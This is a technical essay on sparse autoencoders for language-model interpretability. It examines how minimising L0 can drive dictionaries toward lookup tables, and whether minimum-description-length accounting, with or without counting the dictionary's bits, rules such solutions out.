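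Real activations are less spread out than that, and the estimate depends heavily on how many dimensions they fill. The grid would need about a trillion vectors for activations spread evenly over 20 dimensions, but about 1.2 million for ten dimensions, a dictionary size that people already train.

The scaling law for GPT-4 also suggests that the even-spread estimate is too high for real activations. The law's very rough figure for k = 1 was 10^44 vectors. Evenly spread activations would require about 10^164 for a loss of 0.374 even in 768 dimensions, and GPT-4 probably has more dimensions than that.

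### What the table loses: colours and shapes

A small example shows why a perfect reconstruction can still be a poor explanation. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares two SAEs for a case like this. One has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two are active at a time. The other has nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and one is active at a time.

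Both SAEs reconstruct every coloured shape exactly, but the second has half the L0. Its L1 penalty is also lower. If the dictionary vectors have length 1, the activations of the two active latents in the first SAE add up to 2, while the single active latent in the second has an activation of about 1.41.

An SAE with one latent for each property value can reuse its latents across inputs. With ten properties that can each take ten values, it would need 100 latents, whereas an SAE with one latent for each combination would need ten billion. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that composition matters for interpretability because it lets a person understand the parts without going through every combination.

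Reusable parts also help with new combinations. Suppose blue squares never appear in the training data. The first SAE can learn "blue" from blue circles and triangles, and "square" from red and green squares, so it reconstructs a blue square exactly. The second has only eight vectors. Blue circle, blue triangle, red square and green square tie for the best match, and each matches only one of the blue square's two parts. Even with the best coefficient, the reconstruction misses 75% of the activation's squared length.

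Interventions also become harder. To remove "blue" from the network's activations, a researcher with the first SAE sets one latent to zero. With the second, they have to find all three latents that involve blue and replace each with something that keeps the shape. In the version with ten properties, a billion latents would involve "blue".

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a condition, independent additivity, meant to make such interventions predictable. It requires that a person can understand each latent on its own and that the explanation of several active latents is the sum of their separate explanations. A lookup table meets this condition trivially, because there is never more than one explanation to add. The condition rules out codes in which latents change each other's meaning, but it doesn't ensure that a dictionary breaks inputs into parts.

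Linear probing, a common test for whether a representation contains a concept, also fails to show that the second SAE has no single latent for "red". A linear probe is a weighted sum of latents fitted to predict a label, so a probe for "red" can add up the three latents for red shapes and be right every time. Olah uses a similar example, from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on codes in neuroscience, and argues that a code with one unit per coloured shape has no "red" feature even though a probe can find red in it.

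A unit for every pair has advantages. If a red circle and a blue square appear together, the second SAE could activate those two latents. The first would activate red, blue, circle and square, as it would for a blue circle and a red square. Olah points out that, with a unit for every pair, a later neuron could also respond to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles, which no weighted sum of separate colours and shapes can do. So if the network itself treats certain pairs as units, some combined latents may be correct. But minimising L0 favours combined latents whether or not the network does this.

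### Nobody trains a dictionary without limit

Researchers usually choose D in advance, and the widths they can train are far from the limit. Extrapolating the GPT-4 scaling law to k = 1 gives a loss of 0.72 at 16 million latents, the width of Gao and colleagues' largest SAE. A single latent would therefore explain only about 28% of the variance.

Limited data is another obstacle. A table built from training activations reproduces them perfectly but may do badly on new text. If activations were evenly spread over 768 dimensions, the closest of ten billion stored activations would typically explain only about 5% of a new one. The table would do better on real activations, which are less spread out, but a researcher who measured the loss on unseen text would still notice the difference.

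The linear encoder looks like a third obstacle, since it has to find the right entry with one matrix multiplication and a bias. For TopK with k = 1, this is enough. Set the bias b to zero, use each stored activation xᵢ as a row of E, and give its latent the bias −‖xᵢ‖²/2. For an input x, latent i then has the value

xᵢ · x − ‖xᵢ‖²/2 = (‖x‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖²)/2

before TopK is applied. This is largest for the stored activation closest to x. With 2xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖² as the matching dictionary vector, the SAE returns every stored activation exactly. Budd and colleagues prove a more general result: a TopK encoder with k = 1 can divide the space into the nearest-centre regions of any set of centres, including versions where some centres have a larger reach than others.

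The encoder constrains ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs more, because each latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary. If an activation lies halfway between two others, no such boundary can separate it from both. But Gao and colleagues scale their inputs to the same length, which places them on a sphere, and a point on a sphere never lies on the line between two others. A threshold can then isolate any single activation from the rest, although training may not find the weights that do so.

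Limited width and data keep real SAEs from reaching the limit of one active latent per input, and the encoder does so only in some designs. None of these constraints is part of the objective. When a researcher uses more latents and more data, the lowest L0 at a given loss can only stay the same or fall, and one way it falls is through combined latents.

An SAE can gain latents without moving towards a lookup table. In the simplest version of Michaud and colleagues' model, each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. One latent then reconstructs it perfectly, so a wider SAE uses its extra latents to learn rarer features. But the model assumes that every latent responds to a single feature, which rules out latents for combinations of features. Without that assumption, a latent for a common pair of features can lower the total loss more than a latent for a very rare feature.

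*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) predicted that an L1 penalty would lead latents to represent common combinations of features. The first dataset in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) gave weaker early support for this than it first appeared to. In the discussion of that work, an author conceded that the dataset's true features weren't the intended ones, so the SAE wasn't really learning combinations there.

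Leask and colleagues found better evidence in GPT-2 small. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones. If a latent's dictionary vector had no close match in the smaller SAE, they added the latent. If there was a close match, they replaced the related group of latents in the smaller SAE with the corresponding group from the larger one. As they went from 768 to 12,288 latents in four stages, the additions raised L0 and the swaps lowered it on average, while both tended to improve reconstruction. Some of the swapped-in latents closely matched several latents of the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would match both "blue" and "square".

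They also trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first to see whether those vectors could be broken down further. A latent for Einstein broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The additions are evidence that wider dictionaries capture information that narrow ones miss. The swaps and the Einstein latent suggest that part of the fall in L0 comes from combining concepts that a smaller dictionary keeps separate.

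The same drift is easier to see in images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths to about the same error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the widest and sparsest SAE, many latents looked like nearly complete digits from the dataset, while SAEs of intermediate width had latents that looked like strokes that could belong to several digits. A researcher who chose among these SAEs by L0 alone would pick the one closest to a lookup table of its training images.

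## Measuring an explanation in bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle replaces L0 with the number of bits needed to send someone the activations using the SAE. Unlike L0, this measure penalises width, because picking out one latent takes about 10 bits in a dictionary of a thousand and about 30 in a dictionary of a billion.

### Learning as compression

MDL rests on the idea that any regularity in data can be used to shorten its description. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with three sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about as long as the sequence. The last has four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise random, so about 7,200 bits are enough to describe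 it.

MDL compares explanations of the same data by adding the bits needed to describe the explanation to the bits needed to describe the data once the explanation is known. The best explanation has the lowest total. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to n points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, which take many bits to list. A polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through every point, but describing its n coefficients takes about as many bits as listing the points. This polynomial is like an SAE with one dictionary vector per activation. A curve between these two extremes usually has the lowest total.

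Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to SAEs by imagining a sender who wants to give a friend a set of activations, accurate to within some tolerance ε. The sender transmits the decoder once, followed by a short code for each activation, and the friend runs the codes through the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this two-part code to sending a program's source code along with the compiler. The encoder adds no bits to the message because the friend never runs it.

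The tolerance can apply to the squared error or to how much the reconstructions worsen the language model's predictions. Ayonrinde and colleagues call an SAE ε-MDL-optimal if it has the shortest description of any SAE with a loss below ε. The argument that led to the lookup table also used a limit on loss, but minimised L0 instead of description length.

### The four costs

An explanation's total length in bits includes the bits needed to specify which latents are active, how strongly they are active, the reconstruction error, and the dictionary. One example is a TopK SAE for GPT-2 small with 32,768 latents, 32 of which are active on every token.

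To say which latents are active, the sender has to pick out one set of 32 from all the possible sets. This takes log₂ (D choose k) bits, or about 362 here. A simpler formula gives an upper bound:

log₂ (D choose k) ≤ k log₂ D

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to name the latents one at a time, which is 480 at 15 bits each. This is too high by about log₂ k!, or 118 bits here, because it includes the bits that specify the order of the names, which the friend doesn't need.

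The values take B bits per active latent. Latents are never negative, so an 8-bit number can drop its sign, leaving B = 7 and a cost of 224 bits. Adding this to the simpler formula gives the bound that Ayonrinde and colleagues use for the whole code:

description length per token ≤ k(B + log₂ D)

In the example, the bound is 704 bits and the more exact count is 586. The bound is tight when k = 1, since a single name has no order, and gets looser as k grows. Comparing SAEs by the bound instead of the more exact count therefore favours the sparser ones.

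The bound also determines how much L0 must fall to offset an increase in width. Doubling D adds one bit per active latent, from 22 bits to 23, so the wider SAE has a shorter code only if it reduces L0 by more than 1/23, or about 4%.

The sender can deal with the remaining error in two ways. One is to keep it within the tolerance and send nothing more. The other is to send a correction, and rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the price. In this theory, the rate is the number of bits sent per input and the distortion is the error that remains after decoding. If a quantity has a normal distribution with variance σ², reducing its squared error to δ takes

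½ log₂(σ²/δ)

bits, or none if the variance is already below δ. Each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. If the SAE's error in some direction has a variance of 16δ, correcting it takes two bits. The full price is the sum over d perpendicular directions.

Finally, the dictionary in the example contains 25.2 million numbers. The usual rule in MDL is to send each with ½ log₂ N bits, where N is the number of tokens. Errors in estimates from N tokens shrink roughly as 1/√N, so sending finer detail would be wasteful. With a billion tokens, each number takes 15 bits, and the dictionary adds only 0.4 bits per token. With a million, each takes 10 bits, but the dictionary adds about 250 bits per token, more than the values do.

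This last bit count is the most open to dispute. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another, so an arbitrary choice of code can make the comparison arbitrary.

### Charging for each latent separately

The figure of 362 bits assumes that every set of 32 latents is equally likely. If some latents are active more often than others, the sender can save bits by giving common events short codewords and rare events long ones. Shannon showed that the average length can get arbitrarily close to the entropy of the source, and no lower. The more exact measure that Ayonrinde and colleagues use is the sum of the latents' entropies:

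H = −Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢₐ log₂ pᵢₐ

Here i indexes the latents, a indexes the possible rounded values of each latent, including zero, and pᵢₐ is the fraction of tokens on which latent i has value a. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens and has 32 equally common values when active. Recording whether it is active takes an average of 0.08 bits per token, and recording its value when active adds 0.05 bits. *BitSparse* (2026) derives the same split for storing the activations of ordinary ReLU layers. It also proves that the sum is an upper limit on the entropy of real activations, because uneven values and correlations can only lower it.

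Identifying the active latents can take far fewer bits when some latents are active more often than others. If the inverse relation between frequency and rank that Peter and Søgaard found held for all 32,768 latents in the example, identifying the active ones would take about 250 bits on average instead of 362.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) builds on this but uses a different entropy. It calculates each latent's share of the total activation across a dataset, takes the entropy of those shares, and converts it into an effective number of features. If 1,000 latents have equal shares, the effective number is 1,000, whether one or 50 of them are active on each token. It measures how many latents an SAE uses across the dataset, so it can't replace L0 or the description length of a token.

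Adding up separate entropies is only reasonable if the latents can be treated separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this with independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a whole code and e(zᵢ) the explanation of one latent in it, the condition is

e(z) ≈ Σᵢ e(zᵢ)

Explanations in words can be added by listing them. For example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" make "the big blue bouncy ball". The condition is needed because human memory is limited. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so nobody could understand it if each latent's meaning depended on the others. A linear decoder meets the condition because each active latent adds its own vector, whatever else is active.

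This rules out some of the shortest codes. Suppose half of all objects are red and half are blue, and each is either a circle or a square. Of the red objects, 90% are circles, and of the blue ones, 90% are squares. Sending colour and shape separately takes one bit each. A nonlinear decoder could replace the shape with a latent that means "not the usual shape for this colour". That latent is active on only 10% of objects, so it takes 0.47 bits, and the total falls from 2 bits to 1.47. But someone who sees that the latent is active can't tell the object's shape without checking its colour.

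Independent additivity doesn't necessarily make the description length a sum over latents, although Ayonrinde and colleagues say it does. In the example, the sender could keep the ordinary colour and shape latents and choose the codewords for shape according to the colour. This also takes 1.47 bits, and the friend can still understand each latent alone. So the sum of entropies is an upper limit on the number of bits an understandable code needs, and it is too high for an SAE whose latents are correlated. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow an exception for latents arranged in a tree, where the number of bits needed for one latent depends on whether its parent is active.

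Independent additivity is also easier to satisfy than their discussion suggests. They give raw neural activations as an example of entangled, uninterpretable units, but later say that sending them directly satisfies the condition. A decoder that returns its input unchanged is linear, so it meets the condition even if every neuron is polysemantic.

### What each proposal counts

More than a decade before SAEs were used on language models, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) counted the bits for all four parts of the message in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*. They worked with sparse codes of image patches, usually 8 by 8 pixels. A code could have any number of active vectors, so they used log₂ D bits to send the number, k, and then log₂ (D choose k) bits to identify the set. Each active vector's coefficient needed another bit for its sign, because coefficients could be negative.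 In a typical patch, identifying the active vectors took more bits than giving the sizes of their coefficients, as in the GPT-2 example above. They also sent the remaining error to the precision of the original pixels, so the friend could recover the image exactly.

They encode the dictionary with the ½ log₂ N rule, but predict each pixel of a vector from its neighbours and count the bits for the differences, so smooth vectors take fewer bits. This is sensible for photographs, but it shows that the choice of code builds in an assumption about what a good dictionary looks like.

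Their decoder is linear, but their code exploits correlations. The probability they assign to a vector being active in one patch depends on whether it was active in the patches to the north, west and northwest. This saves bits in the same way as choosing the codewords for shape according to colour.

Ramírez and Sapiro chose the dictionary size by the total number of bits, either adding vectors until the total stopped falling or pruning a large dictionary. On one photograph, pruning left 170 vectors and a total of 5.13 bits per pixel. Adding vectors one at a time gave 34 vectors and 5.19 bits, and a faster version gave 20 vectors and 5.22 bits. The largest dictionary was more than eight times the size of the smallest, but their totals differed by less than 2%. The differences in size come partly from the search methods, but a total that varies so little with size is weak evidence for any particular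 size.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) brought a similar idea to interpretability by suggesting that features might be defined as "the simplest factorization of the activations". It treats the activations as the product of two matrices, the codes and the dictionary, and adds up the information in both. The team measured this information by fitting a histogram with 100 bins to the entries of each matrix and assigning more bits to entries in rarer bins. They plotted reconstruction error on a separate axis instead of converting it to bits. Because all the codes share one histogram, the measure can't use differences in how often latents fire to reduce the total number of bits. The team presented the measure as preliminary and expected to change the formula.

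Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, count all four costs. They study vision models and group dictionary vectors into blocks, but with one vector per block their method becomes an ordinary SAE, apart from allowing negative latents. In that case, ignoring any term that would be negative, their formula for the bits per token is

log₂ (D choose k) + Σᵢ pᵢ · ½ log₂(σᵢ²/δ) + Σⱼ ½ log₂(λⱼ/δ) + D(d − 1)(log₂ N)/(2N)

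The terms cover the active latents, values, remaining error and dictionary, in the same order as above. Latent i is active on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and has variance σᵢ² when active, and λⱼ is the variance of the error in direction j. The formula has no fixed B because each latent gets as many bits as its variance requires. The last term has d − 1 instead of d because only a dictionary vector's direction matters, not its length.

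In practice, Fel and colleagues replace ½ log₂(λ/δ) with ½ log₂(1 + λ/δ), and make the same change for the values, so that the result changes smoothly as δ varies. The two versions agree when the variance is far above δ, but differ when it is near δ. If the error had a variance of exactly δ in all 768 directions, the original formula would give 0 bits for the error and the smoothed one would give 384 bits. That is more than the number of bits needed to identify the active latents in the GPT-2 example, so the smoothing could affect which SAE has the shortest description.

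*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) includes the least in its measure. The sender and receiver agree on the SAE in advance, so the dictionary is not counted. Shannon's rate-distortion problem is to find how much information a code must carry to keep the error below a given limit. The paper keeps the limit on error but uses L0 as the rate. This turns the usual plot of L0 against loss into a rate-distortion curve, but the rate still doesn't account for dictionary width. Unless something else limits the dictionary, minimising this rate leads to the same lookup table.

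| Proposal | Which latents are active | Their values | Remaining error | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Sapiro | In bits | In bits | In bits | In bits |
| Anthropic | In bits | In bits | On a separate axis | In bits |
| Ayonrinde and colleagues | In bits | In bits | Kept below ε | Left out |
| Fel and colleagues | In bits | In bits | In bits | In bits |
| Mencattini and colleagues | Only how many | Left out | Kept below a limit | Left out |

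Ramírez and Sapiro also minimise their total while learning the dictionary, so the dictionary term affects both the vectors and how many there are. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) uses a training objective with squared error, an L1 penalty and a different dictionary term. This term is the sum of each dictionary vector's largest coefficient anywhere in the data, so a vector that is never active adds nothing. The paper interprets the three terms as code lengths for the error, the codes and the dictionary. The match with bits is loose, since a vector with a largest coefficient of 10 adds ten times as much as one with a largest coefficient of 1, although both take the same number of bits to send.

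Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length but leave it out of their calculations. They argue that the sender transmits the decoder only once, while the total length of the codes grows with every token, so the decoder's share becomes negligible with enough data. This is clearly right for the GPT-2 example with a billion tokens, where the decoder adds 0.4 bits per token to a code of 586 bits.

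But the argument assumes that D stays fixed while N grows, and wider dictionaries need more data. In the experiments of Koriagin and colleagues on Llama-3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the smallest adequate training set had about 1,250 different activations per latent at every width. If N is the size of that training set, the dictionary takes 40 to 45 bits per token at every width they tried, compared with roughly 550 to 650 for the code. The dictionary's share is still small, but it no longer shrinks as the SAE gets wider. In a table of the training activations, D equals N, so the bits for each dictionary vector are spread over only one activation.

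## Does description length rule out the lookup table?

Description length rules out the lookup table only if it includes the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their calculations, and if it isn't counted, some lookup table can match any SAE. Counting the dictionary penalises these tables, but the best L0 then depends on how many tokens the dictionary's description length is spread across.

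### The GPT-2 comparison

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate their proposal on GPT-2 small with the bound k(B + log₂ D), setting B to 7 bits. They compare an ordinary SAE with two extremes. One sends all 768 numbers of each activation without an SAE, and the other is the lookup table with a row for every possible 128-token text.

| Code | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary size, D | Published bits per token | Bits by the formula |
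|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Dense activations | 768 | None | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| Lookup table | 1 | about 10^602 | 13,993 | 2,006 |

Bloom (2024), in *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, published the SAE, which reads layer 8.

The published figure for the lookup table, 13,993 bits, doesn't follow from the formula. Naming one of 50,257^128 rows takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 bits for the row's coefficient, which gives 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues multiplied 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7. When a reader asked online how to reproduce their figure, one of the authors confirmed the multiplication and explained that the 7 represented the bits in a number. The author added that the table might not need a coefficient, that 1,999 bits would still exceed the SAE's 1,405, and that the example was mostly illustrative.

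After the correction, the SAE's description is still shorter than the table's, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of ten. The table's description is now also much shorter than that of the dense activations. The dense figure is slightly too low because neuron activations in this layer, unlike latents, can be negative. Including the sign, each neuron needs 8 bits, for a total of 6,144.

Even 2,006 bits is more than the table needs. That is the length when every sequence of tokens gets a name of the same length, although nearly all sequences are gibberish. Bloom gives GPT-2's loss on ordinary text as 3.3, or about 4.8 bits per token. A sender who used GPT-2's predictions to give likely texts shorter names would need about 609 bits on average to name a 128-token text. If the sender went through a text in order, each row would differ from the previous one by one new token, and about 4.8 bits would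 be enough on average.

Counting sets of active latents instead of ordered lists also shortens the SAE's code, from 1,405 bits to about 1,102. Shorter codewords for common latents would reduce it further, but they would have to save another 45% to match 609 bits. The table also reproduces every activation exactly, while the SAE leaves about 7% of the variance unexplained. So the lookup table can beat the SAE on the measure that Ayonrinde and colleagues use, with the dictionary's size left out.

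### A table of observed activations

Ayonrinde and colleagues describe their table as having a row for each activation in the dataset, but 10^602 is the number of possible texts, which is far more than any dataset contains. Bloom trained the SAE on 300 million tokens, so a table of its training activations would have at most 300 million rows.

A somewhat larger table could have a row for each of one billion activations. Identifying a row takes 30 bits and its coefficient takes 7, for a total of 37 bits per token. If the description length doesn't include the dictionary, this table's code is 38 times shorter than the SAE's, and the table reconstructs the activations it contains without error.

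Including the dictionary in the description length reverses the result. Each row of the lookup table is a full activation, which takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits per number. Each row is used for only one token, so the lookup table's total is 5,413 bits per token. The SAE's dictionary of 25,000 vectors is shared among the same billion tokens, so it adds about 0.13 bits per token.

Two of the proposals that include a dictionary term would also penalise this table. At 15 bits per number, Fel and colleagues' dictionary term would come to about 11,500 bits per token. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* uses a term that adds up each vector's largest coefficient, and this would also be large. Every vector in the table serves one token, so if the vectors have length 1, the term equals the sum of the lengths of all the activations and grows with the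 data.

### The dense code at the same error

A table that uses each row only once is the dense code with a pointer added. The sender transmits every activation in full, then sends another 37 bits to identify which one to use. Whether an SAE beats such a table therefore depends on whether it beats the dense code, which the figure of 5,376 bits doesn't show.

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is "slightly unfair", because the SAE loses some information and they treat the other two codes as lossless. The difference is large, since 7 bits per number give far more precision than a 7% error requires. Applying the rate-distortion formula to all 768 dimensions gives

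768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits

This is an upper limit on the bits the best dense code needs. The formula is exact for a normal distribution, and *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (Gastpar and Sula, 2024) surveys results showing that no other distribution with the same variance needs more bits. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* proves the same limit by applying the best scheme for normally distributed numbers to numbers with some other distribution. The error stays the same, and the information sent cannot increase.

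Reaching the limit requires encoding many activations together. Rounding each number separately is much simpler but takes up to about a quarter of a bit more per number, or about 1,670 bits in total.

The dense code may also need far fewer bits than the limit. Activations usually vary more in some directions than in others, and a good code gives more bits to the directions that vary more. The best allocation for normally distributed data is called reverse water-filling, which *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues, 2024) summarises and then extends. The sender applies the rate-distortion formula to every direction with the same target error, called the water level, and adjusts that level until the errors add up to the amount allowed. Directions whose variance is below the water level get no bits, so their whole variance becomes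 error.

For example, suppose 77 of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance and the other 691 share the rest equally. With a 7% error, the 77 directions take about 3.5 bits each and the others take a third of a bit each. The total is about 500 bits, a third of the limit.

At the same error, the SAE uses 1,405 bits, while a dense code needs at most 1,473 and possibly far fewer. The more exact count for the SAE is 1,102 bits, but a dense code could be that short too if the variances are uneven enough. If the activations were normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, no code could use fewer than 1,473 bits at this error. The SAE's shorter code therefore shows that the activations have some structure, but that structure could be uneven variance instead of sparse features. Telling which would require measuring the variance in each direction at layer 8 and calculating the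 water-filling total.

The result also applies to the observed activations. If the sender may store each row with a 7% error, the billion-row table takes at most 1,473 + 37 = 1,510 bits per token, including its dictionary. That is 7% more than the SAE's 1,405 bits by the published count, a much smaller gap than the one between 5,413 and 1,405.

### Any SAE has a matching table

Description length can't rule out one-hot solutions if it doesn't count the bits needed to store the dictionary. If an SAE sends 1,405 bits per token, it can send at most 2^1405 different messages, and the decoder turns each message into one reconstruction. A one-hot dictionary could store each of these reconstructions as its own row, and naming a row would take at most 1,405 bits. The coefficient would take no bits because it is 1 for every row.

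For any activation, this table can return the same reconstruction as the SAE, or a closer one if it has one, so its error is no higher than the SAE's, even on unseen text. It has an L0 of 1, and its code is no longer than the SAE's. Measuring code length by the sum of the latents' entropies instead of the simple bound changes little, because the table's code is then at most about 1.5 bits longer than the SAE's.

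So an SAE with more than one active latent can beat the best lookup table by at most a bit or two. Ayonrinde and colleagues found a large gap because they compared against a wasteful table. The matching table is absurd because of the size of its dictionary, which has 2^1405 rows, far more than the number of tokens the model was trained on.

Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary still doesn't rule out every lookup table. The friend could generate all 2^1405 rows by running the SAE's decoder on every possible message, so the SAE's dictionary and a few lines of instructions would describe the whole table. That table is only the SAE written in another form, and a reader would do better to study the original. But a short rule can also describe the evenly spaced grid, which contains no information about the network. Naming one of the roughly 2^1470 vectors in a grid over all 768 dimensions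 would take about 1,470 bits, almost the same number as the dense code needs, because both figures measure how many activations a code must distinguish at a 7% error. Counting the dictionary's bits penalizes tables only if the sender has to describe each row separately.

### Pricing wider dictionaries for GPT-4

The lookup table is an extreme case, and researchers more often choose between SAEs with dozens of active latents and wider ones with fewer. The joint scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 gives the dictionary size needed at each k to keep the loss at 0.374. The next table lists the description length of each of these SAEs, again with B = 7.

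GPT-4's number of dimensions isn't public, so the calculation assumes 10,000. At 16 bits per number, each dictionary vector adds 160,000 bits to the whole message. Averaged over the 40 billion tokens in Gao and colleagues' run with 16 million latents, that is 0.000004 bits per token.

| Active latents, k | Dictionary size, D | Bits per token for the code | Bits per token for the dictionary | Total |
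|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 131,072 | 1,536 | 0.5 | 1,537 |
| 32 | about 525,000 | 832 | 2 | 834 |
| 16 | about 4.1 million | 464 | 16 | 480 |
| 8 | about 112 million | 270 | about 450 | about 720 |
| 4 | about 47 billion | 170 | about 187,000 | about 187,000 |
| 2 | about 6 × 10^16 | 125 | about 2 × 10^11 | about 2 × 10^11 |
| 1 | about 10^44 | 154 | about 10^39 | about 10^39 |

If the dictionary's own length isn't counted, the code keeps getting shorter until k is 2. Halving k halves the number of latents to name, which saves more bits than the longer names add. From k = 64 to k = 32, for example, each active latent goes from 24 bits to 26. The code gets longer only from k = 2 to k = 1, where the bits per active latent more than double, from 63 to 154.

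A minimum at k = 2 instead of k = 1 is hardly a defence against lookup tables. If the width exponent at k = 1 were twice as large, a single active latent would need about 80 bits and would have the shortest code in the table. The rows below k = 16 are rough extrapolations, but the trend is already clear from k = 64 to k = 16, where description length without the dictionary falls each time the SAE gets sparser, just as L0 does.

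When the description length includes the dictionary, the minimum among the table's rows moves to k = 16. Testing every integer k puts the minimum at k = 12, with about 13 million latents and a total of about 421 bits. Counting sets of latents instead of ordered lists doesn't change which row has the shortest description length, with or without the dictionary. The dictionary's size is negligible at k = 64 but exceeds the code's at k = 8, so it starts to matter as the SAEs become extremely wide.

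### How many tokens share the dictionary

The minimum of 12 depends on the dataset having 40 billion tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume a very large dataset when they leave out the dictionary. With a dataset that large, a wider dictionary also adds less description length per token, which moves the minimum towards the lookup table.

In the GPT-4 table, going from k = 16 to k = 8 saves 194 bits per token but requires about 108 million more vectors. The savings equal the bits needed to describe the extra vectors after about 89 billion tokens, only a little more than twice the length of the training run. Going from 8 to 4 takes about 74 trillion tokens to reach that point, and going from 4 to 2 takes about 2 × 10^20. Any fixed dataset limits how wide the best dictionary can be, but with unlimited data the result is the same as if the dictionary's description length were not counted.

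The result also depends on whether every SAE has to explain the same number of tokens. If each GPT-4 SAE had to explain only 1,250 tokens per latent, the ratio from the Llama experiments of Koriagin and colleagues, every dictionary would add the same 160,000/1,250 = 128 bits per token. This wouldn't change the order of the SAEs, so the minimum would return to k = 2.

MDL avoids this by comparing explanations of the same data, which means fixing N before comparing widths. But MDL gives no rule for choosing N. The data could be the SAE's training set, the text someone wants to explain, or all the text the model will ever process, and these choices would favour different dictionaries.

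### Unseen text, tolerance and dataset

Requiring a low loss on unseen text also excludes some lookup tables. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend using the test loss when the dataset is small, and they stopped training early when their SAEs for handwritten digits began to overfit. Fel and colleagues likewise calculate the bits for the remaining error from held-out activations. If a table stores training activations but does badly on new ones, it would fail Ayonrinde and colleagues' tolerance or need many bits for corrections under Fel and colleagues' rule.

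The limit on test loss rules out a table of the observed activations even when the description length leaves out the dictionary, but it would also rule out that table if a researcher minimised L0 instead. It doesn't rule out tables that cover unobserved activations. The table of all 128-token texts reproduces new texts of that length exactly, and a fine enough grid approximates any activation closely. With the trillion-vector grid for activations spread evenly over 20 dimensions, identifying a vector and sending its coefficient would take only 47 bits.

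In their paper, Ayonrinde and colleagues say that MDL can "typically" discount one-hot and other extremely sparse solutions. In a footnote to an earlier online version, they say they can't always strictly rule these solutions out, because the result depends partly on the loss tolerance and the dataset.

A lookup table can be the shortest description of data with many exact repeats, even when its dictionary is included. The table of observed activations takes 5,413 bits per token when each row is used for only one token. If each row were used for four tokens on average, the dictionary's contribution would fall to 1,344 bits per token and the total to 1,381, slightly below the SAE's 1,405.

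The error tolerance matters because a single active latent is enough when a large error is acceptable. At a loss of 0.72, the GPT-4 formula allows either one active latent out of about 17 million, a width that people already train, or two out of about 11,000. If the dictionary's bits aren't counted, the first takes 31 bits per token and the second 41, so the one-hot solution has the shorter description. Dividing the dictionary's bits among 40 billion tokens raises the first to 98 bits per token and leaves the second at 41. The formula is an extrapolation at such small values of k.

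Fel and colleagues try to make the tolerance less arbitrary by measuring how much error they can introduce before performance on a task drops. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and tested how well simple classifiers and predictors still worked on them. Preserving 80% of the variance left image classification and segmentation essentially unaffected, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. These activations also have 768 dimensions, so the limit for a dense code is about 892 bits at 80% and 1,276 bits at 90%. Both the tolerance and the baseline that an SAE has to beat therefore still depend on the task.

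## Combined and nested concepts: where L0 and description length disagree

An SAE with dozens of active latents per input is far from a lookup table, but pressure for a low L0 still pushes it in that direction. Broad latents split into narrow ones, or stop responding to some of the examples they should cover. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed description length partly to limit this. In two cases small enough to work out by hand, the more specialised latents always give a lower L0, but whether they also give a shorter description depends on how the sender chooses the codewords.

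### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues described it after training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. The smallest SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

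Of the three base64 latents, one was active mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text. The researchers hadn't expected the model to make that last distinction, so they learned something about the network from the larger dictionary.

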